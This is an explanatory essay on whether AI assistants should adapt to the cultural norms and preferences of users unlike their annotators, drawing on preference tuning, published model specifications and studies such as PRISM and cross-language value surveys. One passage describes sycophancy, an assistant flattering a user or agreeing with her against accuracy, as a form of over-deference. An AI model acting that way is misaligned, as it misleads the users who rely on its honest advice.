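# Should an AI Assistant Defer to the Preferences of Users Unlike the People Who Trained It?

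## What does it mean for an assistant to defer to its users?

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. OpenAI and Anthropic each train a handful of models and offer them to most of the world, so a nurse in Manila and a retired judge in Oslo may ask the same system the same question and get much the same answer.

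An assistant's default is what it does when nothing in the conversation tells it to do otherwise. An assistant defers when it lets the preferences or norms of the people it serves decide how it responds, and its default would have been different. For example, an assistant that gives everyone short answers is not deferring to a user who happens to like them. Whether a response counts as deference therefore depends on the default, which several groups of people help set.

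### Where the defaults come from

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in text taken mostly from the web. In doing so, it picks up facts, languages, and the ways the writers of that text argue, apologise and give advice. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that many of those writers have no idea their words are used this way. Developers also shape the collection of text when they decide which pages are good enough to keep.

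A model fresh from pretraining can continue almost any text, but it has no settled way of answering a question. Developers give it one using feedback annotators, people they pay or recruit to write, rate or compare responses. In preference tuning, annotators see two or more responses to the same request and pick the better one. The developer commonly trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjusts the assistant to produce responses the reward model scores highly. If most annotators prefer advice to speak up over advice to wait, the assistant will tend to advise later users to speak up, wherever they live. The procedure does not require the annotators to resemble those users. Annotators also don't always apply their own standards. Ziems and colleagues note that a project manager or the client who ordered the data often chooses which values to favour.

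In Anthropic's "Constitutional AI" method, an AI model does part of the annotators' work by using written principles to critique and revise its own responses during training. The principles that Anthropic published in 2023 came from sources including the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to Fortune (2026). The method shifts some influence from the people who judge responses to the people who choose the principles. But the model's interpretation of a word such as "respectful" still comes from its earlier training.

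Anthropic and OpenAI now both publish long documents on how their models should behave. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote *Claude's Constitution* mainly for Claude, and Anthropic uses the text in training. OpenAI's Model Spec is mainly for human readers and describes how the company wants its models to behave, but not how it trains them to behave that way. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defines a default as the assistant's "best guess" at what to do when neither the user nor the business has stated a preference. It says the company does not leave such guesses to the model's intelligence because many questions have no answer that everyone accepts, and somebody has to choose between trade-offs that intelligence alone does not settle. Both companies add that their models do not yet fully behave as the documents describe.

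The choices change over time. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, the first of them faithfulness to human intent. One reason, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions do not address. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reported that the company dropped most of its detailed style rules so that style follows users' preferences more closely. OpenAI also added a default of following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and in practice, and thought many of the new examples too easy to settle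 hard cases.

After a model is trained, a business that builds a product on it can give it standing instructions, usually in a text that the user does not see. Anthropic calls such a business an operator and OpenAI calls it a developer. The user then adds their own requests. Askell and colleagues describe this arrangement as layers in which operators adjust the assistant within Anthropic's bounds and users adjust it further within the operator's. For instance, a user can have the assistant give harsh feedback without diplomatic softening. The layers can conflict, as when an operator has written "Respond only in formal English" and a user writes in French. The operator may have cared about formality and forgotten that some customers speak French, or may really have wanted English. Askell and colleagues suggest that the assistant might answer formally in both languages.

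In its March 2026 account, OpenAI lets the assistant adjust its tone and style based on hints from the context, but requires an explicit instruction to change defaults such as truthfulness or objectivity. This distinction matters for users very different from the people who built the assistant, because the assistant often has only hints to go on. A place name, a turn of phrase or a form of address may suggest where somebody lives without showing what that person wants.

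### What a user's background can change

An unfamiliar population is a group of users with few or no members among the people whose judgements shaped the assistant. The same group can therefore be unfamiliar to one assistant and not to another. It can be a nation, a profession or an age group. A population may also be unfamiliar because it supplied no annotators, even if it wrote a good deal of the web. The assistant may then be able to describe that population's customs in detail but, by default, give advice that ignores them.

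Suppose a user tells the assistant that she values frankness. A coworker keeps presenting wrong sales figures at the Monday meeting, and she asks whether she should correct him there, in front of everyone. She works in a city where people expect indirect feedback. A colleague who spots a mistake mentions it in private or passes it on through a third person, and a public correction shames the person who receives it. Suppose also that most of the annotators liked plain speaking, so the assistant's default is to tell her to speak up in the meeting, politely and with the right figures at hand.

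The user's background changes some of the facts that a correct answer depends on. Emergency numbers, tax years and employment laws vary from place to place. An assistant that gives a user in France the American emergency number has made a factual mistake, and correcting it requires knowledge, not deference. A false belief doesn't become a local fact because most people in a place hold it. It is also a fact that colleagues in the user's city expect to be corrected in private, and one can establish this without deciding whether the custom is good.

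Her background may also affect how formally the assistant addresses her, at what length, and how much it softens what it says. She has said that she likes frankness, so the assistant can be blunt with her, even when its advice is to keep quiet on Monday and see the man alone. How the assistant talks to her is separate from how it advises her to talk to other people, and an assistant that treats "direct" as a single setting will confuse the two.

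A norm of conduct is a group's shared expectation about how to act, which a member may or may not personally endorse. This user evidently has doubts about the local one. Her colleagues expect a private word, but concluding that she should have one requires a further reason. Perhaps it will work better, or she owes her colleagues some respect for their ways, or she would rather not be the office outsider.

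Some differences concern contested values, on which people disagree even when they agree about the facts and customs. For example, they may disagree about whether exposing errors matters more than protecting a colleague's standing, or whether a junior employee may contradict a senior one. Askell and colleagues note that what is considered appropriate on political, religious and other divisive subjects may vary across regions and cultures, and they want Claude by default to give balanced information and keep its political opinions to itself. People in the same city also disagree about these things, so "the values of the population" may not refer to anything definite.

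Norms of conduct often reflect contested values. Suppose men in the user's office correct one another openly, and only women have to do it indirectly. Her question about Monday's meeting looks the same as before, but an assistant that advises her to follow the custom now also takes a position, even if only implicitly, on how much unequal treatment women should put up with.

### A person, a group or a government

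In the coworker case, the assistant might defer to the user, who prefers frankness, or to the group around her, which has a norm of indirectness. Telling it to "respect the user's culture" does not settle which it should choose. The user has the stronger claim over what is hers to decide. Askell and colleagues write of her right to make decisions "within their own life and purview", and how she conducts herself at work surely belongs there. But whether to embarrass her coworker is not a matter for her alone. Although he gives the assistant no instructions, his interests still count, as a patient's do when a doctor uses an assistant to write clinical notes. Ziems and colleagues call such people indirect stakeholders.

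A government might also intervene, for example by publishing a code of workplace harmony and asking AI companies to make their assistants discourage criticism of superiors, on the ground that this is how the nation's people live. The government might be right about the custom, but its statement is weaker evidence of what people value than their own conduct and words, and weaker still if it punishes people who contradict it. To judge uses of power, Askell and colleagues ask whether the process was fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can check the result, and whether the actors work in the open. They did not write these tests for claims about culture, but the tests apply well to them. A rule that an elected parliament adopted after public debate has a stronger claim to represent a population than an unpublished request to a company.

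Laws are also facts about local life that a user needs to know. If she could be fined for publicly criticizing a manager, the assistant should tell her so, which it can do without deferring to anyone. It would defer to the government if it advised her as though she agreed with the law, or left out the arguments against it. Such deference is hard for a user to notice because a government's wishes usually reach an assistant through the developer or a local partner, who adapts the product for a whole country (localization), and the conversation may show no sign of this.

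### Four ways to respond

If the assistant keeps its default, it tells the user to raise the figures in the meeting: "Say that you have different numbers, and put them on the screen." The advice suits her taste, so she has no reason to complain until she sees how her colleagues react. An assistant may keep its default on purpose, after weighing the local norm, or because it has no information about where she works, and she would read the same words in either case.

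The assistant can describe the local norm and leave the choice to the user. It might say, "Many people where you work would take a correction in front of the team as a humiliation, and would expect you to go to him first. If you speak up anyway, you may meet some coolness afterwards." The assistant can describe the norm without endorsing it, just as, in an example from Askell and colleagues, it can explain what a tarot card means within the practice without claiming that the cards predict the future. This gives the user information she may have lacked. But the description has to be true of her office, and a confident claim about what "people there" expect can easily be a stereotype.

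The assistant can ask, and the useful questions are those whose answers would change its advice, such as whether she has seen anyone corrected in that meeting, whether the man is her senior, and whether she mainly wants the figures fixed or also wants mistakes to come out openly. An assistant rarely knows the user's whole situation, and OpenAI (2025) told its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to ask where appropriate. But questions take the user's time. Askell and colleagues want Claude to ask when a request is truly ambiguous, but they also say that needless questions in simple tasks make an assistant annoying.

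Alternatively, the assistant can follow the group's norm instead of its own default and advise the indirect route: "Catch him alone before Monday and ask where his numbers come from. That gives him the chance to fix them himself." If it doesn't mention the norm, the user cannot tell that the advice was based on an assumption about her city, so she cannot correct the assumption if it is wrong.

Adapting to the user herself would change little in this case, since she already prefers the default advice. The two match only because of who the annotators happened to be. If they had come from her own city, the assistant would probably have advised a private word by default, and deferring to her would have meant telling her to speak up.

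An assistant can combine these options, and a good reply might describe the norm in one sentence and ask a question in the next. The options are harder to keep separate when the assistant does the work itself. If the user asks it to write the message to her team, it has to choose between a direct and an indirect draft, even if it would avoid taking a side in conversation.

### Too much deference and too little

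Over-deference means adapting when the assistant should have held its position, and under-deference means the reverse. An assistant over-defers to the group if it advises the user to keep quiet for the sake of harmony when a client is about to sign a contract based on the wrong figures. It under-defers if it sends her into the meeting without considering how the office works, or lectures her that indirect cultures are dishonest.

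Over-deference to a person is often sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when accuracy or the user's interest calls for something else. Telling this user that her frankness is admirable and that her colleagues will surely come to value it would be sycophantic if the assistant had good reason to expect the opposite. Over-deference to a group need not flatter anyone, and it may annoy the user whom the assistant assumes is a typical member.

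A single reply can therefore defer too much to the customs of the user's city and too little to the user herself. Suppose she explains that she knows the custom, has thought about it and means to break it, and asks only for help with the wording. An assistant that keeps steering her towards a private word makes both errors. Its reply could be described as culturally sensitive, but it doesn't give her the wording she needs for Monday.

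## Whose judgements shaped the assistant's defaults?

In the example of the Monday meeting, the assistant recommended speaking up because most of its annotators liked plain speaking. Tracing a real assistant's habits to particular people is harder, and some of the clearest figures on who trained these assistants come from systems that are now several years old. OpenAI trained InstructGPT (2022), a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the judgements of about 40 contractors. The people who rated Sparrow, a DeepMind research chatbot from the same year, all lived in the United Kingdom, and 81% of them were white. OpenAssistant, an open project from 2023, relied on volunteers, 89.1% of whom were male. The volunteers' median age was 26.

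Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) complained in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that existing collections of human feedback tended to come from small or narrow groups, gave little information about the raters, and seldom documented how the collectors had defined the values at stake. OpenAI's Model Spec does not provide this information for ChatGPT, since it leaves out how the company trains its models.

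Even a full list of annotators would not settle whose standards they applied. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) treats the way developers structure the work as part of a model's standpoint, alongside the annotators' own views. It mentions Kenyans who were paid a dollar an hour to choose between responses. If a client in California tells an annotator in Nairobi what a good answer looks like, the rating may reflect the client's taste.

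### How ratings become a default

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets out the usual way of fitting a reward model's scores, r, to annotators' choices, the Bradley–Terry model. In it, the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B is

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The formula has no term for the annotator. If 60% of annotators prefer the advice to speak up in the meeting (A) and 40% prefer the advice to speak privately (B), the best-fitting score for A is higher than the score for B by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41, regardless of who the 40% are.

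In the ideal case, tuning on these scores makes the model's probability of giving a response proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets how hard the tuning pushes towards high scores (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*). If β is 10, an illustrative value, and the original model gives the two pieces of advice equally often, the tuned model recommends speaking up about 98% of the time. Only 60% of annotators preferred that advice, but a user would hardly ever see what the other 40% preferred.

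Annotators can also choose only among the responses they see. If every response recommends speaking up, nobody can choose one that recommends a private word. This is a practical problem because the Community Alignment dataset paper found that 21 leading models showed much less variety than people in five countries.

### What PRISM found

Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to connect ratings with the people who gave them. In November and December 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Samples of 300 people each from Britain and the United States roughly matched those countries' censuses by age, gender and ethnicity, and the rest of the participants came from 33 smaller national studies. The sample still skewed towards white, Western and educated people.

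Each participant first answered a survey about their background, values and how they wanted an AI model to behave. They then held about six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something important to them, and two on something people in their community disagree about. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the highest-rated model. This produced 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so the ratings probably reflect the participants' own standards more than ratings made to a client's instructions would.

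Most participants in the survey agreed that factual, fluent and helpful answers were important. They disagreed about how much a model's alignment with values mattered. The average rating was 54 out of 100, with a wide spread on both sides. People may therefore differ over whether they want deference at all.

In the first of three case studies on the data, Kirk and colleagues tested whether different people bring up different topics, and found that to some extent they do. Women and non-binary participants discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people, and Americans asked about abortion more than participants in any other region. About 11% of the links tested between identity and topic passed a strict statistical threshold that about 1% would pass by chance. But different people also raised many of the same topics. When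 the researchers grouped closely similar opening messages, 84% of the groups were at least as diverse as a random draw of participants would have been. In one group, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists. Participants who asked the same thing still differed over which answers they liked.

The second case study ranked the 21 models by how often participants preferred each one to its rivals. The ranking varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model from Meta fell seven in Asia, and a model from the French company Mistral rose seven in Africa. The ranking also varied by topic, and one model, Zephyr, did well on controversial topics but poorly in open conversation. However, when the researchers drew random samples of 100 participants, the order of the top ten models was nearly random, so some of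 the regional shifts may be noise. The researchers also found that length, formatting and refusals explained only 6% of the variation in scores. This analysis did not measure the influence of demographics.

In the third, the researchers calculated how well a single model chosen by a small group would suit everyone else. Groups of 10 or 20 people picked poor models more often than groups of 100. People who were not men tended to do worse when 100 American men chose than when a representative sample did. A panel of 100 white Americans did slightly better than a representative panel for the population as a whole, but left non-white Americans worse off. A developer that measured only the average would have counted that as an improvement. Even the most popular model in the American sample won only 45% of the time when participants compared it with up to three others.

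### The group, the person and the conversation

PRISM shows that the choice of raters matters, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between raters comes from their backgrounds. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) estimates this from several datasets in which people judged whether content was safe. Adding demographic information improved predictions of their judgements in all but two of the datasets. On average, it accounted for 5.25% of the variation between raters. The other 95% or so was between raters in the same recorded demographic categories.

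Some apparent group effects disappear under closer analysis. If five older women each rate 200 comments and one of them is unusually strict, her strictness will look like a trait of older women in an analysis that treats the 1,000 ratings as independent. *Who and What?* (2026) reanalyses POPQUORN, a 2023 dataset whose creators had reported demographic effects, and finds that none of the effects is significant once the model allows for differences between individual annotators. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports no significant effect of gender on how people labelled tweets, after allowing for the tweets and their languages. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) also finds no relevant association with annotators' backgrounds. These results warn against inferring a group's values from a few of its members, though they concern labels for short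 texts, and a person's background might matter more for advice about family or work.

Individual raters are also inconsistent. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), neither demographics nor psychological traits predict how inconsistent a rater will be, in PRISM or a second dataset. The inconsistency depends on the combination of rater and topic, so a developer cannot remove it by screening out unreliable raters in advance.

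In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how differences between groups' judgements affect the models trained on them. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Men judged the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants found them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. Yet members of the same group often disagreed. Their agreement on toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

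The researchers then trained seven models on one group's ratings or another's. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by about 3.5 points out of 100, and training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by about 5. These differences were small but consistent across the models. How the researchers handled disagreement between raters had a larger effect. Compared with no training, toxicity fell by 24 points when they kept every rating, by 16 when they took a majority vote, and by 4 when they used only the responses on which all raters agreed. Averaging the ratings leaves one label per response, as majority voting does, yet it worked nearly as well as keeping them all, so a shortage of data probably does not explain why majority voting did worse.

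A model trained on Black participants' ratings scored lower on emotional awareness than one trained on white participants' ratings. The scores came from another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which matched human experts in 85% of cases. The gap may mean only that GPT-4o-mini's scoring differs from Black participants' ideas of what emotional awareness looks like.

Two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants returned to compare models that had learned from their ratings. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tuned one copy of Meta's Llama on all the participants' pooled ratings, and another that also learned a profile for each participant. In a blind test of four models, participants chose the individually tuned model's first answer in 31.8% of trials, the jointly tuned model's in 28.5%, and the original Llama's in 22.0%. After a longer conversation, their rankings no longer clearly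 favoured either tuned model over the other. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning what participants liked as a group.

Part of that improvement came from length, since the tuned models wrote more and participants liked longer answers. After an adjustment for length, the individually tuned model kept an advantage over the original, while the jointly tuned model lost much of its advantage. Individual tastes may therefore matter more than the first percentages suggest. Kirk and colleagues describe the shared ratings as diverse feedback, but they did not train a comparison model on an equally large set of ratings from a narrow group, so their experiment cannot show that diversity, rather than more feedback of any kind, made the difference.

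### What the base model contributes

A developer short of raters from some country might ask an AI model to simulate them. Kirk and colleagues tested this in PRISM-X by giving GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, each participant's background, values and stated wishes, and asking it to rank the same conversations. Its rankings came close to the human ones in aggregate but were much worse for individuals. GPT-4o identified a participant's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, while participants' own ratings matched their top choice 69% of the time. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they chose different topics from the real participants and were more like one another. AI feedback of this kind could reproduce average preferences but miss the people who differ from the average, whose views a developer would want it to supply.

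An AI judge also brings leanings from its own training. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and the others on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every item in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. One developer had trained a model of each kind on the same human preferences, and the Llama-based one still scored "Freedom" highest while the Gemma-based one scored "Love" highest.

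To test whether more human feedback would remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both starting points on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training, and never closed. With 100,000 or more, it largely disappeared between Llama and Gemma, but models built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from both. Another team's reward models, trained by a different method, showed a striking gap even after more than 630,000 comparisons. These results concern single words, which are very different from advice about a colleague's sales figures, although earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in longer answers.

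The base model therefore affects preference tuning in two ways. It supplies the original probabilities that tuning adjusts, and it is usually the starting point for the reward model that directs the adjustment. Two companies could hire the same annotators and use the same instructions but still end up with different defaults if their base models differ.

### Written principles and the culture of Claude

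Written principles are another source of defaults, and *From Bias to Positionality* says that documents such as Claude's constitution express their designers' standpoint. Models do not fully follow these documents, so finding out which values users encounter requires testing the models' behaviour.

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, ran such a test on the May 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4. The World Values Survey asks people in many countries the same questions about religion, family, politics and morals. Pourdavood chose 55 of its questions, prioritising those on which countries differ most, and put each to Claude five times, telling it to pick the option that best represented its view. He compared the answers with national averages from up to 90 countries. He also rewrote every question as a request for advice. For example, the question of whether homosexuality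 is justifiable became a message from a father whose son has just come out and whose own parents want him to condemn it.

Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), and least with those of Pakistan (0.29) and Libya (0.28). The United States ranked 14th. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's position was outside the range of national averages. For example, Claude rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02.

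Pourdavood then added a sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt" to the requests for advice, using 12 countries in turn. On average, this had a negligible effect on the position behind the advice. In the 11 countries for which he could check the direction of any change, the position moved in only a quarter of cases, and 60% of those moves were towards the country's own average. Claude told users that the matter depended on their own culture or values in only 3.5% of replies. How it gave advice varied more by subject than by country. It gave a plain recommendation in 80% of replies about gender and family, but in 13% of those about abortion, euthanasia and other moral questions, where it usually presented several views and leaned towards one.

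The finding that Claude is more extreme than any country is weaker than it sounds, because it compares one respondent with averages. Many individual Swedes or Brazilians would also answer 10, which is outside the range of national averages on that question. The forced choice between options may also have pushed Claude towards the ends of the scales. Pourdavood chose divisive questions, which made differences easier to see, so the results do not describe Claude's values on everyday matters. For the finding about advice, another instance of Claude coded the replies, though a human coder agreed closely on a sample of 40. The only description of the user's circumstances was a single sentence naming a country, and a user who explained what her family expected might get different advice.

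The constitution also may not have caused the pattern. Pourdavood suggests that human feedback draws a model towards the middle of its raters' opinions, while a principle such as "choose the response that is least discriminatory" pushes it to the end of the scale. But preference tuning can also produce extremes, as the 60% majority in the meeting example shows, and he did not test a comparable model trained without a constitution. When he removed the survey instruction, Claude's refusal rate rose from 15% to 44%, but the answers it did give hardly changed. The instruction therefore probably did not create the values, which could have come from the constitution, the annotators or the web. The model also predates the constitution that Anthropic published in 2026, so the test provides little evidence about the effects of that text.

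### Does a model reflect one group?

Early studies encouraged the idea that a model holds the opinions of a particular group of people. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared models' answers with American opinion surveys and found that the models leaned towards the views of liberal, college-educated people. Durmus et al. (2023) made a similar comparison with international surveys and found that models underrepresented views from outside the West.

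Elle's study of reward models found the closest match with a different group, people from the South and people with less formal education. She converted the scores that seven openly available reward models gave to each survey answer into a distribution of opinions, and compared it with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The choice of reward model strongly affected how close the match was. On PRISM's questions, agreement with all participants together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. The order of the groups was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.67 between one model's ranking and another's. The correlation was high for income (0.91) and political party (0.83) but only 0.42 for education, so the finding about education is less consistent across models.

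Santurkar and Elle could both be right, since they studied different models and measured those models' opinions differently. A reward model scores answers, while an assistant writes them. But a developer that had read only one of the studies would have recruited the wrong people to correct the models in the other.

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, looked for the group of people whose judgements about harmful content were closest to those of language models. They had two Llama and two Qwen models label posts and comments from four datasets for hate speech, violence, offensiveness or unacceptability. They then took the cases where a model chose a label that no human annotator had chosen, and summarised in three numbers how far the model's predictions were from the human labels. This summary is the "ghost annotator". They compared it with similar summaries of real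 annotators from one dataset with a good balance of backgrounds, and counted how many members of each of its ten largest groups were among the quarter of annotators closest to the ghost annotator. A group with no special resemblance to the model would have about 25% of its members in that quarter.

When the model's summary came from that same dataset, the nearest group differed from model to model. The larger Llama was nearest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania, with 35% in the closest quarter, and the smaller Llama to men of the same age from the Indian cultural sphere. The smaller Qwen was nearest to young Arab men, and the larger Qwen to young Indian women. Young men from sub-Saharan Africa were the most distant group for the smaller Llama but the second nearest for the larger one. On this evidence, even two models from the same company do not reflect the same group.

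The other three datasets gave the opposite impression. All four models were nearest to the women from Oceania, at about 29%, and farthest from the young men from sub-Saharan Africa, at about 22%. Lai and colleagues take the agreement between models from different companies as a sign of a shared bias, probably from pretraining. The agreement could also come partly from the method. Three numbers leave little room for models to differ, and the figures are almost identical across models and datasets. The summaries also leave out every case in which a model agreed with at least one person, which makes them a questionable basis for judging whom it resembles.

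Lai and colleagues point out that young men from sub-Saharan Africa were the largest group in the pool, with 169 members, and conclude that recruiting more annotators from a neglected group will not be enough to bring models closer to that group. But the researchers used the pool to measure the models, not to train them. Testing whether these men could have changed a model's defaults would require training one model on their judgements and comparing it with another trained on the same number of judgements from elsewhere.

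## How do assistants now treat users from different places?

When Pourdavood's test messages named the user's country, the position behind Claude's advice hardly changed. Many users never mention their country, but every user writes in some language, and an assistant's behaviour might vary with that language even if a stated country makes little difference.

### Claude in twenty languages

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, studied real conversations instead of survey answers. It sampled 309,815 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, in which users had asked for something subjective, such as advice on whether to take a new job. The sample included about 5,000 conversations for each pairing of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) with the service's 20 most common languages.

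The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values Anthropic had compiled in an earlier study of conversations from February 2025. They merged values with similar meanings, which left 339, such as encouragement, accuracy and harm reduction. A Claude model then read each conversation and marked whether each value appeared in the replies. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

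Comparing 339 values across 20 languages would produce thousands of small differences, so the researchers looked for values that tend to appear together. Replies that show encouragement often show positivity too, and are less likely to show accuracy, so one axis from warmth to rigor can summarise many values. A second axis runs from deference, meaning accommodating what the user wants, to caution about possible harm. The third runs from depth to brevity, and the fourth from candor about uncertainty to "execution", meaning a polished and confident answer. The four axes capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values, so replies differ in many ways the axes miss.

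People may use different languages for different things. If Hindi speakers asked for comfort more often and Russian speakers asked for criticism, Claude would look warmer in Hindi simply because it gave people what they asked for. The researchers therefore adjusted for the task, the topic and the user's own values.

After these adjustments, Claude still expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it was polite and playful and affirmed people's ideas. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. It showed the most deference in Arabic and the most caution in English. Anthropic gives the example of a business plan that one person shows Claude in Hindi and another shows it in Russian. Claude's comments could leave the two of them disagreeing about how good the plan is.

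Claude's replies varied most between languages on the warmth and candor axes, and less on deference and depth. Language therefore seems to affect Claude's manner more than its readiness to go along with users. However, the deference axis also includes accommodating replies that Claude would have given by default, and the warmth axis does not separate good manners from sycophancy.

The differences between the three models were small. The largest was Opus 4.7's lean towards caution, at 0.24 standard deviations from the average conversation. If positions on the axis follow a bell curve, about 59% of that model's conversations were more cautious than average, compared with 50% for a model with no lean. Anthropic calls the variation between languages meaningful but has not measured how it affects users.

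The labels are another weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, assigned them, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. If it mistook ordinary Hindi politeness for warmth, Claude would be rated warmer in Hindi than a Hindi speaker would find it. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out some remaining bias.

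The study also cannot show how Claude treats Indians or Egyptians, because it compares languages rather than nationalities. Arabic speakers live in countries from Morocco to Iraq, and an engineer in Bangalore who writes in English may get the same cautious, exacting manner as somebody in Leeds.

Anthropic says Claude's values vary by language "in ways we didn't deliberately choose", and it does not know why. It suggests that training may instil consistent values more effectively in languages with plenty of data, and that some languages' data may contain more professional writing. Anthropic also does not know how much variation is desirable, since languages have their own conversational norms and Claude may be responding to them. Claude's constitution lists values such as warmth and honesty but does not specify how they should vary by language.

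### Does the language bring local values with it?

If Claude's manner changes with the language, its opinions might also move towards those of the language's speakers. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested this by putting 101 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, in seven languages and for 13 countries. It measured the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between each model's answers in English and local people's answers, then measured it again after changing the prompt.

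The models' answers started at a distance of about a third from local opinion. Changing only the language altered many answers, but Gemini moved just 0.012 closer to local opinion and the other three models moved further away, by up to 0.034. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) reports few statistically significant differences between English and Chinese within any one model, which suggests that the models express much the same values in both languages.

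A user's country or language might affect an assistant's advice differently from its survey answers. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked three models about ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or a disagreement with a manager. Some prompts stated the user's country and were written in both English and the local language, so that only the language differed. Claude's advice was slightly more group-oriented in the local language, and Gemini's was slightly more individualist. Both shifts were about 0.14 on a five-point scale, and GPT-5.4 showed no clear shift. Other AI models scored the advice, and differences this small might not appear again if the experiment were repeated.

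Jeripity Venkata's main finding is that the models' advice was more individualist than local opinion, but the comparison is doubtful because it uses question 75 of the World Values Survey as a measure of attitudes to women's careers. Wedgwood and colleagues, working with the same edition of the survey, class that question under trust in institutions.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

An assistant that adapts its advice to a place needs to know what people there consider acceptable. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates of these norms with a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. The survey combined 15 behaviours, such as arguing, laughing and kissing, with 10 situations to make 150 scenarios. Participants rated each scenario from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate)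 to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each society, five times per scenario.

To measure whether the models made societies look too similar, Eriksson and colleagues calculated a ratio for each scenario:

compression = (standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies) / (standard deviation of the survey averages across societies).

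A ratio of 1 means that the model's societies differ as much as the real ones. The four models averaged between 0.43 and 0.49, so where two societies were a full point apart in the survey, a typical model would place them less than half a point apart. Removing sampling noise from the survey variation raised the ratios only to between 0.47 and 0.54. Within a single society, the models spread their ratings of the 150 scenarios more widely than people did, so they were not simply avoiding extreme numbers.

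The researchers tested whether the models could identify which societies are stricter about which behaviours, even if they understated the differences. For each scenario, they correlated the models' estimates with the survey averages across societies. A model that halved every difference could still score 1. The models averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, so they often had the pattern wrong as well as the size of the differences. Within one society, their estimates for the different scenarios correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87. The models were fairly accurate about which behaviour suits which situation, but much less so about how societies differ.

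The models did best on kissing and flirting, for which GPT-5's correlations with the survey were about 0.6. They did poorly on ordinary behaviour such as talking (0.07 for GPT-5) and reading a newspaper (0.11). They were more accurate on behaviours that people tend to call vulgar, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in those. GPT-5's correlation was 0.16 for arguing, the behaviour closest to a dispute over sales figures.

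These prompts were in English, so Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 of the scenarios for 16 societies in the languages of the original survey. The correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the models recovered between 22% and 69% of the missing variation. Claude's variation between societies grew the most, with its ratio doubling from 0.41 to 0.82, but its answers matched the actual differences only slightly better, with the correlation rising from 0.24 to 0.29. In a further test with Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, the extra variation matched the survey better for two of the models but not for the other two.

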